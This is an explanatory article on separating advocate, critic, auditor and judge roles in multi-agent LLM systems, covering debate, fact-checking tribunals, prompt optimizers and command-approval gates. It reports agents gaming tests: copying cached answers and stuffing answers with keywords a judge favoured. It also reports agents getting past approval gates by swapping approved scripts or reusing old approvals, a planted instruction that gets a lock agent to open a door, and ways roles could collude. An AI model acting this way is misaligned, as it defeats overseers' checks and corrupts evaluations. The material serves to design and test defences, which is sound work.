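# Role separation in multi-agent LLM systems: advocates, critics and judges without the power to give verdicts

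## Roles, verdicts and the case for separating them

A multi-agent LLM system divides one task among several agents. An agent is a call to a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots, with its own instructions, context (the text the model receives) and permissions (the files and tools it may use). Two agents may run on the same model, in which case they differ only in what they receive and what they may do. Designers write a role profile for each agent that states its task, what it may read, what it may produce and what it must not do.

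Suppose a system has to check the claim that new bus lanes cut a city's road accidents by 40 per cent. It has a council report showing that accidents on one avenue fell from 50 to 30 in the year after the lanes opened, and a police table showing that accidents across the whole city fell from 1,000 to 960. An advocate, an agent instructed to argue for one side, presents the council report as support. A critic, which some papers call a challenger or skeptic, looks for faults and counter-evidence. It objects that the report covers only one avenue and submits the police table. A judge assesses what the other two have submitted.

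The judge can assess a single piece of evidence ("the council's figure is accurate but concerns one avenue"), which is a finding, or decide the whole case ("the claim is false"), which is a verdict. The system returns or acts on the verdict. An auditor is a judge whose profile allows findings but forbids verdicts.

Readers can learn little about how a system works from its role names alone. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which models evaluate other work and sorts the roles into four groups: adversarial roles raise objections, perspective roles read the case through different identities, analytical roles extract checkable evidence, and verdict-control roles combine partial judgements or stop the discussion. According to the survey, the same label may refer to a persona described in a prompt, a fixed sequence of steps, ordinary code or a component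 with tools. Adversarial roles are mostly prompts, while verdict-control roles are more often code or a fixed workflow.

### Separation of duty

The older of the idea's two origins is in accounting and computer security, where separation of duty is the rule that no one person may carry out a sensitive transaction from start to finish. For example, the clerk who orders the goods does not also confirm the delivery and approve the payment. David Clark and David Wilson made the rule a central part of their 1987 model of commercial security, which was designed to keep records correct rather than secret, the priority in military models. The reasoning goes back at least to 1973, when Roger Needham observed that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it.

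*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to LLM agents and makes it measurable. In its example, a bank may owe a client compensation. If the case handler has direct access to payments, the handler can make the payment alone. If the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve one, both must act. For any outcome, Chen and colleagues look for the groups of participants that can bring it about only if every member takes part. The size of the smallest such group is the minimum number of participants who must act together, which is one in the first arrangement and two in the second.

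The measure distinguishes two ways of adding an agent that look alike on an organisation chart. It counts as separation if the outcome now requires the new agent's contribution, and as what Chen and colleagues call replication if the new agent is just another that can produce the outcome alone. Three fact-checking agents that can each publish a verdict are replication, so the system is no safer against a single bad agent than it was with one fact-checker.

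Among people, the rule also relies on the clerk and the approver being different people, who know different things and could each lose their job. This may not hold for agents, because an advocate and an auditor may be the same model with different prompts.

### AI safety via debate

The other origin is *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes training AI systems through a zero-sum game so that people can supervise them on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

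"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska, the other says Bali, and Bali sounds better to the judge. The first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have considered every destination and every obstacle, but can follow this one line of argument to its end, and strong opponents will have focused it on the point that matters.

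Irving and colleagues support the intuition with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge can carry out a check *H* quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*. A judge who works alone computes *H*(*q*). A judge who receives evidence *x* from one expert can settle any question of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds?", and these questions make up the class NP. If an opponent may answer with *y*, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds?". Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" in turn. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is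 far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained agents do not play perfectly.

Their one experiment was small and involved no humans. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the honest debater's success depended on making the dishonest debater name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest debater won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, whereas a language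 model can misquote a source. Later work used ordinary language. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes free-text debates with quoted evidence before judges who had limited access to the source, and compares them with advice from a single consultant.

Current role systems borrow the courtroom picture from the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues but leave out much of its mechanism. Debate was a way to *train* agents through repeated play in which they were rewarded only for winning, and after training the debate need not take place. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, with language models, the idea became a procedure in which copies of one model answer, read each other's answers and revise. Some variants then gave the copies opposing sides and a judge. An advocate in such a system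 argues because its prompt tells it to, and typically gains or loses nothing by the result. It also cannot choose its side, so it may have to defend a falsehood. The 2018 debaters pick their own answers and may even pick the same one, and Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to lie. The hope that honesty is the winning strategy therefore does not simply carry over to agents with fixed roles, and a system built from them needs its own safety argument.

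### D3, a court in which models decide

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026), a paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL, describes a conventional design, a court that decides which of two answers to a question is better. Each answer has its own advocates, which are instructed to be persuasive rather than impartial. A judge scores both sides' arguments on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and reasoning. Then a panel of jurors, models with personas such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, reads the anonymised transcript, and each juror votes independently. The majority decides the verdict, and the judge's scores break a tie.

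The system has two forms. In the one that uses less compute, three advocates per answer write their defences in parallel in a single round. In the longer one, a single advocate per answer argues over several rounds, revising its case using the judge's feedback, until the scores settle or the budget runs out.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions with recorded human preferences, the shorter form agreed with people 85.1% of the time and the longer form 86.3%, compared with 72.5% for a single model judge. But the advocates may have contributed little to this gain. When Harrasse and colleagues measured the effects of the system's parts separately, going from one juror to five added 8.8 points and giving the jurors personas added another 3.8. Those two gains add up to the full difference between 72.5% and 85.1%. The shorter form also used about three and a half times as many tokens (the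 word fragments that models process) as the single judge, and the longer form used even more.

Role separation depends on who has the power to decide. D3 forbids its advocates to decide, but its jurors, which are also language models, decide the whole case. In the main experiments, every role ran on the same model, GPT-4-Turbo. A stricter design would let models argue and assess arguments but not vote on the outcome.

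### Three meanings of "no agent gives the verdict"

Descriptions of such systems use this phrase, or something close to it, for arrangements that differ a good deal.

In the weakest sense, only the advocates and critics lack the power to give a verdict, while a model judge or jury may still give one. D3 works this way, so "no agent" does not accurately describe it.

In a stronger form of role separation, no model may give the verdict, and a fixed rule computes it. Pavlíček and colleagues call their version a Tribunal. Some roles propose quoted findings, an auditor assesses them, and code derives the verdict or abstains, which means the procedure finishes without a decided verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes another version, in which a component that is "not an LLM role" turns the results of individual checks into a status. Broadly, a claim is refuted if any mandatory check is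 refuted, and verified only if every check holds.

"Without the power to give verdicts" can also mean that a person decides and the models only prepare the case. The 2018 debate proposal starts from this arrangement. But because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's judgements and letting it judge most debates, so a model would give the verdict in those debates.

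Whether a system with a fixed final rule belongs in the stronger class depends on what its agents pass to that rule. If they pass findings, the step from evidence to decision lies outside the models, at least on paper. A rule that receives verdicts is only counting votes, as D3's majority count does. The panel that *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes also works from verdicts. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert each give one with a confidence value, and deterministic code combines the three, applying any two-agent majority before it considers the skeptic's veto.

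### The safety argument and its five premises

The case for the strict design is that a wrong verdict should require more than one failure. An advocate may misread or exaggerate a source, obey instructions that somebody planted in a document, or pursue an aim of its own. In each case the critic has a chance to expose the fault, the auditor can reject the finding, and no agent can turn the fault directly into a decision. This argument depends on five premises.

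1. *The limits hold.* A prohibition in the prompt, an instructed limit, works only as long as the model obeys it. A mechanical limit, which designers impose through code, permissions or withheld information, does not depend on obedience. If the limits fail, the roles run together: the critic starts to concede and the auditor starts to argue. The system still has several agents, but it has lost the checks they were there to provide.

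2. *The verdict is really outside every agent's power.* If this is false, one agent decides and the rule or the person merely records the decision. Nobody has to break a rule for that to happen. In the bus-lane case, a single finding that the police table contradicts the claim may settle the verdict, and then whoever controls that finding controls the outcome. A person who approves whatever summary a model writes is in much the same position as the rule. There is also the cruder route of tampering with the system. Irving and colleagues considered a debater that hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever.

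3. *The other roles do not sway the judging agent.* Findings should follow the evidence, not the skill or insistence of whoever presents it. If they follow the presentation, the advocate reaches the verdict through the auditor, and its formal lack of power costs it nothing. Where a person decides, the premise has to cover the person as well. Irving and colleagues worried about exactly this, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

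4. *The roles fail independently.* Suppose an advocate puts forward a false finding in one case out of ten, and an auditor accepts one false finding out of ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a false finding gets through in one case out of a hundred. If the auditor misreads exactly the passages that the advocate misreads, it gets through in one out of ten, and the auditor has added cost and no safety. Such a shared error needs no contact between the agents, only the same blind spot. The 2018 proposal runs both debaters on the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that neither outclasses the other. That helps to make the contest fair, but a copy may also be a poor detector of its twin's mistakes.

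5. *The roles do not collude.* Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' joint aim against the purpose or rules of the system. Separation of duty among people has the same weak point, since a clerk and an approver who conspire can defeat it. If agents collude, the advocate supplies a false finding, the critic keeps quiet and the auditor lets it pass, while the record shows a procedure in good order. Irving and colleagues relied on the opposition of interests to prevent this, and warned that rewarding both debaters together could lead them to agree on consistent lies. Opposed prompts do not create opposed interests.

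The last two premises are easy to confuse in practice because a failure of either can produce the same transcript, in which every role agrees on a wrong answer. The two failures need different remedies. Using different models for different roles may reduce shared errors, but it doesn't stop two agents from coordinating if they can exchange messages. Blocking those messages doesn't correct a misreading that both agents learned in training.

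Even if all five premises hold, the argument covers wrong verdicts but not missing ones. If an auditor rejects every finding, a rule like the Tribunal's has no findings to apply to, and the case ends in an abstention. In the terms of the bank example, a verdict may require two agents, but one can prevent it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to an undecided case. A disputed claim can wait for a human fact-checker, but failing to issue a warning in time may do as much harm as issuing a wrong one.

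## How limits on a role are enforced

### The parts of a role profile

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) includes the role profiles from a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. The first agent to run, the Issue Spotter, must extract the parties, facts and legal issues from a user's question into a fixed set of fields. It receives only the question, and it may not answer it, cite any law or predict who will win.

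The agent's task, inputs and outputs already prevent much of what the prohibitions rule out. The agent runs before the system has searched the statute, so it receives no legal text, and its output has no field for an answer. It could still put an opinion in the free-text field for facts.

Another agent in the system, the Worker Counsel, is an advocate whose profile requires it to argue strictly for the worker, which is an instructed limit. The profile also bars it from searching the statute and describes this ban as "enforced in code". The ban is a mechanical limit because the function that calls the agent gives it no search tool.

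Designers enforce limits on a role in six common ways. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are prompt instructions, required output formats, withheld information, no memory between calls, removed tools, and checks in code that override a model's approval.

### Instructions and output formats

An instruction is the easiest limit to impose, and it can cover behaviour that code cannot recognise, such as exaggerating a source. But it works only if the model obeys. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to seek explicit approval before any dangerous operation on a computer, then ran each on 150 cases five times. The models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing counts a request for confirmation as letting the operation through, pessimistically assuming that an unsupervised agent would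 approve its own request, so the figure overstates how often the models disobeyed outright. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers repeatable, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

The position of an instruction in a prompt can matter as much as its content. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system of agents that rewrite another agent's prompt to raise its test scores. One such prompt opened a section with an emphatic order to read a reference file, and in four test cases an agent without file tools kept trying to read it until time ran out. Adding a line later in the section that told the agent not to call tools it lacked fixed two of the four cases. Putting nearly the same text at the top of the section, marked as taking priority, fixed all four.

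A schema, or required output format, lists the fields and values an agent may submit. Code can check outputs against it, which stops an agent from submitting the wrong kind of output. For example, an auditor that may only mark each finding "accept" or "reject" has no field for a verdict on the whole case. The auditor can still accept a false finding, because the schema doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

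The order of the fields can affect quality too. Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the scoring instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5. Exact agreement with the reference scores started at 46.3% and never rose above that during those rounds. Wahi then changed only the output format, requiring the model to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. However, human experts had provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had provided the rest.

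Designers also have to decide what happens when an output breaks the format. In an early prototype of Wahi's, an optimizing agent replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced loose prose without scores, and the surrounding code filled in a 3 for every missing score. These 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder prompt. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a safer convention, in which a crashed or malformed output counts as a failure and never as evidence. A judge that fails returns a value other than "yes" or "no", so that no code can read it as a pass.

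### Withheld information and no memory

An agent cannot quote a document it has never received, or favour another agent whose name it has never been given. The Tribunal of Pavlíček and colleagues hides from its auditor which role proposed a finding. PROCTOR shows only training cases to the agents that diagnose faults and write changes, and keeps a separate set of test cases out of all their prompts so that they cannot tailor a change to those cases.

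Models can still draw on what they learned in training when a text is withheld from them. The roles in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* do so even though their prompts contain no subject knowledge. Withholding a text also limits critics, who cannot object to evidence they have not seen.

An agent without memory starts each call with only the text that the system sends it. It cannot build up private conclusions over many cases or learn from experience what a particular grader favors. Anything it passes on must go through a record that other roles and people can read. Removing memory does not prevent mistakes that the model repeats on every call.

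The protection is also lost when designers make exceptions. PROCTOR restarts its writing agent for each round of changes, but lets it keep the conversation while it revises a rejected draft, for up to three attempts. This makes revision efficient, but the agent also learns what the grader will accept. Wahi admits that a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only be more closely fitted to the grader.

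### Removed tools

A model without the tool for an action can't take that action, even if it tries. Wahi saw how much this matters when agents under test had access to a folder of cached results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers from it. On 47 contract cases, the agents scored 100% with the folder, but 68.1% with the same task instructions in a sandbox (a closed environment, here without tools or old files). The pattern recurred on all six test sets that Wahi compared, with scores of 100% when the files were accessible and between 35.3% and 88.9% when they were not.

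LabourCrew controls what its two opposing advocates may cite by giving them no search tool. Agents in separate roles search the statute and place passages on a shared ledger. Faria and colleagues compared this with a version that differed only in letting the advocates search. Over 500 questions, 6.4% of claims were unsupported when the advocates could search freely, and 1.2% when they could not.

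Faria and colleagues say that the restriction makes it impossible to cite text the system has not retrieved. Removing the search tool cannot achieve that alone, since an advocate can still invent a passage number or misquote a real passage. Two checks in code deal with those cases. One marks a claim as untrusted if it cites a passage that was not retrieved, and the other removes claims whose quotations do not appear word for word in the cited passage. (The Tribunal also checks quotations in code.) These checks do not catch a claim that quotes the law accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Part of the measured gain may also come from how "unsupported" is defined. Faria and colleagues say the freely searching advocates were mostly citing material that had never reached the ledger, which the system could not verify even where it was relevant.

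An agent may still be able to use a tool that has been "removed" from its role, so the restriction is worth checking. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, each role has a fixed list of tools. On one of the two software platforms the system supports, the list is a mechanical limit that determines what the agent can do. On the other, which the experiments used, the list is an instructed limit that appears only in the prompt, although some roles also ran in an isolated sandbox.

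Somebody may also edit the profile later. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) proposes keeping an agent's editable instructions apart from the part of the system that carries out its actions. The list of procedures the agent may start is on the closely audited side, so changing the agent's instructions cannot give it new powers. The evidence comes from a single author's pilot system. In an earlier build, Xi found that the instructions had no influence on execution, but only because nobody had connected the two, so the next software update could have removed that limit.

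### PROCTOR and checks that outrank a model

A check in code can reject an action even if every model in the system approves it. It is the strongest of the six means because no argument can change its result, but it catches only what its designers thought to specify. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) studies rules that limit when a reviewing agent may overrule another, and warns that an incompletely specified check can reliably protect the wrong objective.

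Wahi built PROCTOR around such checks. The system has four roles, and its verdict is whether to change the prompt of a target agent that does work such as reviewing commercial contracts.

- The *Critic* receives the current prompt and the training cases that the target agent failed, and explains what went wrong. It may not propose new prompt text, because an agent that writes the remedy might invent a diagnosis to suit it.
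- The *Optimizer* receives the diagnosis and drafts a patch, a small set of edits to the prompt. It may not run tests or apply the patch.
- The *Teacher* is a judge. It grades the patch on whether it generalises beyond the failed cases, keeps the prompt's structure intact, stays concise and gives instructions that the target agent can carry out. It may not rewrite the patch or apply it.
- The *Orchestrator* runs the tests and the mechanical checks, keeps the records and applies patches. It may apply only a patch that has passed both the checks and the Teacher.

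The first three have no tools and start each round without memory. Before the Teacher sees a patch, code checks that it adds no more than one example and makes no more than two edits to the instructions (five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring). The code also checks for text that tells the target agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services. Finally, it applies the patch provisionally to make sure the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format.

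Wahi writes the acceptance rule as two conditions. Let *S* be the current prompt, *p* the patch and *S* ⊕ *p* the patched prompt. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check and 0 if it fails any. *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves and 0 if it does not. *R* is the share of training cases that the target agent passes. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

*M*(*p*) ∧ *T*(*p*) = 1,

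where ∧ means "and". It then runs the training cases again and keeps the patch only if

*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

The Teacher can therefore block a patch but cannot force one through. By the measure of Chen and colleagues, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher are truly separate, since none of them can change the prompt alone. But the Orchestrator has all the tools, so it could change the prompt alone if it ignored the rule. Wahi deliberately concentrated power in the Orchestrator so that every important action passes through one point that people can audit.

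Over about fifty rounds on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the target agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| An agent passed a deliberately impossible test case | 1 |

The Teacher wrongly approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate. Each had also passed the mechanical checks, and one cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher reads a patch but cannot tell how it will behave, so only the second test run revealed the damage.

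Some of the 13 events that Wahi presents as bad changes that never took effect are weaker evidence than that. In the placeholder incident, the prototype promoted the empty prompt, and by Wahi's own account only a human audit caught it. The impossible test case appears to come from the runs in which agents copied cached answers. It was originally an authoring mistake that required an absurd answer, and Wahi later used such cases deliberately to detect cheating. The two patches with too many examples arose because the shared instructions allowed three examples and the code allowed one. On this reading, the checks that run before the Teacher's review stopped three clearly unwanted patches, all of which instructed the target agent to use tools.

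The second test run also has a weakness, because on some suites a model decides whether a case passes, even though comparing the two pass rates is mechanical. Wahi describes an optimizer that identified the keywords one such judge favoured and made the target agent begin every explanation with them. The measured pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. A rule that keeps any patch with a higher pass rate would keep that one. Held-out cases can reveal gross overfitting to the training cases, but PROCTOR sets none aside in suites with fewer than twenty cases, which make up most of its suites.

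All of this comes from one author's field report. The suites ranged from 9 to 100 cases, every agent ran on one family of models, and outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the systems are private.

### A worked set of role profiles

Wahi also proposes splitting up the judge itself. In Wahi's view, a single judge has to gather facts, argue for a high score, argue for a low one and then decide, and it tends to settle on the favourable reading. The proposal gives each job to a separate agent. For a system that rates the quality of code, the profiles look like this:

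| Role | Task | Works from | May produce | May not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Establish the facts | The code | A structured inventory, the record | Score the code or describe its quality |
| Advocate | Argue for the highest score the record supports | The record | Arguments that cite entries in the record | Rely on facts outside the record |
| Challenger | Argue the case against | The record | Alleged defects, some of which carry a fixed cap on the score | Decide how much a defect matters |
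| Adjudicator | Decide the scores | The record, both arguments and the scoring guide | Reasons, followed by scores | Accept a defect without checking it against the record |

In one of Wahi's cases, a program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. A single judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its tidy naming, whereas a human expert gave it 1. Under the proposal, the Examiner would list the memory as acquired and never released. The Advocate could still praise the naming. The Challenger would report the leak, and the Adjudicator would check the record and confirm it. The leak would cap robustness at 2, and the overall score could then be no higher than 2, because it may not exceed any individual score of 3 or below.

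Wahi offers this as future work and has not run it, so nobody knows whether it would judge better than a single model. The Adjudicator still gives the verdict, and even the caps depend on it, because they apply only to defects that it confirms. Code would have to compute the scores from the confirmed defects for the caps to be mechanical limits rather than another instruction in a prompt. The Examiner also has considerable influence, because the Challenger cannot cite a leak that is missing from the record. Wahi names two other risks: four calls cost more than one, and debate tends to raise confidence without raising accuracy.

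### Separation of duties for agents that act

PROCTOR's agents can do little harm beyond spoiling a prompt, but Jing applies separation of duties to agents that run commands and change files, and assumes that the agent itself is hostile. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is ordinary code with a file of 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person, and treats no answer as a refusal. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared. The fourth role, the auditor, reviews the log on a schedule and has no part in deciding what runs. It differs from the Tribunal's auditor, which reviews findings.

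The gate can receive actions as structured requests, each with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths. This avoids a problem with ordinary commands, where the same deletion can be written in many ways and rules that match text miss some of them. Each approval covers only the exact bytes of the file that will run and can be used only once.

Jing added both conditions after tests exposed flaws. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get a harmless script approved, swap its contents and run it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to misuse approvals, because agents could reuse old ones. Limiting each approval to one use raised the rate to 100%.

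Jing's benchmark contains 313 cases. The table below gives the results for 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules and for 54 harmless tasks. As in the test of prompt instructions, a request for human approval counts as permission.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
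| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a second check of the file just before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The second file check made no difference to these attacks because it targets attempts to tamper with an action after approval. It raised the share of those attempts that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came entirely from the sandbox, which restricts where a program can write regardless of the gate's decision. Much of the protection therefore came from confining the program, and dividing the decision among roles would not have provided that protection alone.

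The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran a subset of attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The two rates nearly match, but the five attacks that succeeded were not the five that the model had predicted. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area because the file was on another drive. Running the same attacks with the sandbox on and off was a better test of its value. Of the 88 attacks that Jing could compare, 45 succeeded only when the sandbox was off, and none succeeded only when it was on.

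However, 6 of the 54 harmless tasks failed. The gate had not denied any of them, but the sandbox blocked them because its permitted area was smaller than the gate's, much as PROCTOR's code allowed fewer examples than its instructions did. The gate uses no model tokens and took 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision when the log was empty. Searching a log of 50,000 lines for its oldest record took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 after an improvement. The auditor can review only the records that are in the log, and until Jing added a lock, the log lost 9.7% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did.

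Jing, the sole author, tested on one Windows computer and did not study collusion, including agents approving each other's requests. The method also carries over only partly to systems that assess claims, because a gate can check whether a file is in a permitted folder, but no similar rule can establish whether a police table contradicts a claim about bus lanes.

### Rules for who may call or message whom

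Even when each agent is limited separately, one can get another to do what it cannot do itself. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrate this with a household system in which one agent searches the web and another controls the smart lock. The search agent has no tool for opening doors, but an instruction planted in its prompt leads it to ask for help unlocking the front door, and the lock agent unlocks it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack because a program misuses its authority on behalf of one with less. An advocate that cannot publish a verdict could likewise try to get an agent that can to publish one.

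Ji and colleagues respond with mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs the whole system and individual agents cannot change it. They define a tool call by its agent, tool and arguments, and a message by its sender, recipient and content. Any action outside the smallest set of calls and messages needed to fulfil a user's request counts as privilege escalation. In the example, that set includes a web search but not the message to the lock agent.

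Nobody can list *T*ᵩ in advance for every request, so the framework approximates it with labels and paths. It labels each agent as trusted or unverified, and gives each tool several labels, including how sensitive its use is. As the system runs, the framework draws a graph with an arrow wherever information passes between users, agents, tools and databases. A policy names a pattern in this graph, a condition on the labels, and a response: allow, deny or ask the user. One policy denies any path of the form

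agent *A* → … → tool *B*

if *A* is unverified and *B* has more than low sensitivity. The dots stand for any intermediate steps, so the policy covers the route from the search agent through the lock agent to the door. The message still arrives, but the framework blocks the call that would open the lock.

A designer could add role labels and write a similar policy for an advocate and the tool that publishes verdicts. But an advocate's findings are supposed to influence the verdict through the auditor. A policy that covers indirect paths would block that legitimate route, while one that covers only direct calls would leave that route open to manipulation. The graph records that information travelled from the advocate to the auditor, but not whether it was a sound finding or a trick.

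The framework stopped every attack in two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On one of them, AgentDojo, 39.1% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so their evidence on such attacks consists of case studies. In single-agent tests, the framework raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools, and its false-alarm rate was 5.1% on tasks that needed three or more. They switched the policies off in the multi-agent usability tests because the tools were simulated, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown.

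They also assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile text from outside prompts them to, which leaves out an agent that pursues its own aim. The framework allows any action that matches no policy, so an action stays permitted if the designer forgets to write a rule against it. Users can also add exceptions by choosing to always allow a pattern that triggered a warning. Progent, another policy system for agents, is stricter on this point. According to Xi, an agent's permissions can shrink automatically but need approval to grow.

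## Procedures in which no agent gives the verdict

Checking claims requires reading evidence, which no simple rule can do. The Tribunal of Pavlíček and colleagues therefore uses language models to read the evidence, but uses code to derive the verdict from the models' readings.

### How a Tribunal hearing works

A hearing starts from a claim and a packet of passages, usually eight. Two agents, the Advocate and the Challenger, propose findings. Their prompts are identical except for one line, which instructs the Advocate to make the strongest complete case the evidence supports and the Challenger to look for counter-evidence, missing qualifiers and errors of context. Either may submit findings for or against the claim, and the prompt instructs both never to manufacture an opposing position. Unlike the advocates described so far, the Tribunal's Advocate doesn't have to defend a position. The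 Challenger does not see the Advocate's reply.

Each finding is marked "supports" or "refutes" to show its relation to the claim, and includes quotations as evidence. Code checks each quotation against the passage it cites and drops it if it does not appear there as one unbroken stretch of text, or if it has fewer than two words or fewer than eight characters.

The Auditor then receives the claim, the passages and the surviving quotations, but not the name of the proposing agent or the relation that agent asserted. For each finding, it decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. It also states whether the evidence concerns the same things, period and population as the claim, and confirms that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim.

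Code admits a finding to a ledger only if the Auditor's reading matches the relation the proposer asserted, the scope matches, both confirmations are present and no further rule blocks the inference. One such rule requires a refutation to copy the words of the claim it refutes. Another requires the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. If the proposer offers a quotation as support but the Auditor reads it as refuting the claim, the code leaves the finding out instead of recording it as a refutation.

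Let *S* be the number of admitted findings that support the claim and *R* the number that refute it. The code then applies this rule:

- If *R* ≥ 1 and *S* = 0, the verdict is "refuted".
- If *S* ≥ 1 and *R* = 0, the verdict is "supported".
- If *S* ≥ 1 and *R* ≥ 1, and nothing in the evidence resolves the disagreement, the verdict is "conflicting".
- If *S* = 0 and *R* = 0, the hearing abstains.

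A certificate consists of a decided verdict with its admitted findings and citations. A final agent writes an explanation of the certificate. If that agent's own verdict differs from the one in the ledger, the code records the disagreement and keeps the ledger's verdict.

Suppose the claim is "Taxis may not use the city's new bus lanes", and the packet has three passages. A council leaflet reads "The new lanes are for buses and bicycles only." The traffic order reads "Licensed taxis may enter the lanes after 8 p.m." A newspaper reports, "Taxi drivers protested outside the town hall on Tuesday." The Advocate submits the leaflet and the newspaper as support, and the Challenger submits the traffic order as a refutation. All three quotations are genuine, so all three findings reach the Auditor.

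The Auditor finds that the leaflet shows the claim is true. It finds that the newspaper does not show whether the claim is true or false, because the drivers could have been protesting about anything. It reaches the same finding for the traffic order, reasoning that an evening exception leaves the general ban in place. The ledger now holds one supporting finding, so *S* = 1, *R* = 0 and the verdict is "supported".

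If only the reading of the traffic order changes, and the Auditor decides that a ban with an evening exception is not the ban the claim describes, the code admits the Challenger's finding as well and the verdict becomes "conflicting". The table shows every combination of the two readings that matter here.

| Auditor on the leaflet | Auditor on the traffic order | *S* | *R* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
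| Claim is true | Neither | 1 | 0 | Supported |
| Claim is true | Claim is false | 1 | 1 | Conflicting |
| Neither | Claim is false | 0 | 1 | Refuted |
| Neither | Neither | 0 | 0 | Abstention |

The proposers submit the same findings in all four rows, and the code follows its rule correctly each time.

### Accuracy and cost on 300 claims

AVeriTeC is a public dataset of real-world claims, each with one of four reference verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues took 300 of its claims (105 supported, 105 refuted and 45 with each of the other two verdicts) and gave every procedure the same packet for each claim. The packet mixed evidence collected by the dataset's annotators with items written for other claims, and no procedure could search for more.

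The experiments compare the Tribunal with a single judge, which reads the packet once and returns a verdict, and with a vote across five runs of the same judge on the same question, each with the passages in a different order. In a fourth arrangement, a Tribunal certificate replaces the judge's verdict, which stands if the Tribunal abstains or fails. All the figures in the table come from one 9B model (about nine billion weights) in every role. A Tribunal abstention counts as "not enough information".

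| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Difference from single judge, in points (95% interval) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five | 196 | +3.3 (+0.3 to +6.7) | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | −7.3 (−12.7 to −2.0) | 17,244 | 111 |
| Judge with certificates replacing its verdict | 195 | +3.0 (0.0 to +6.0) | about 21,000 | 157 |

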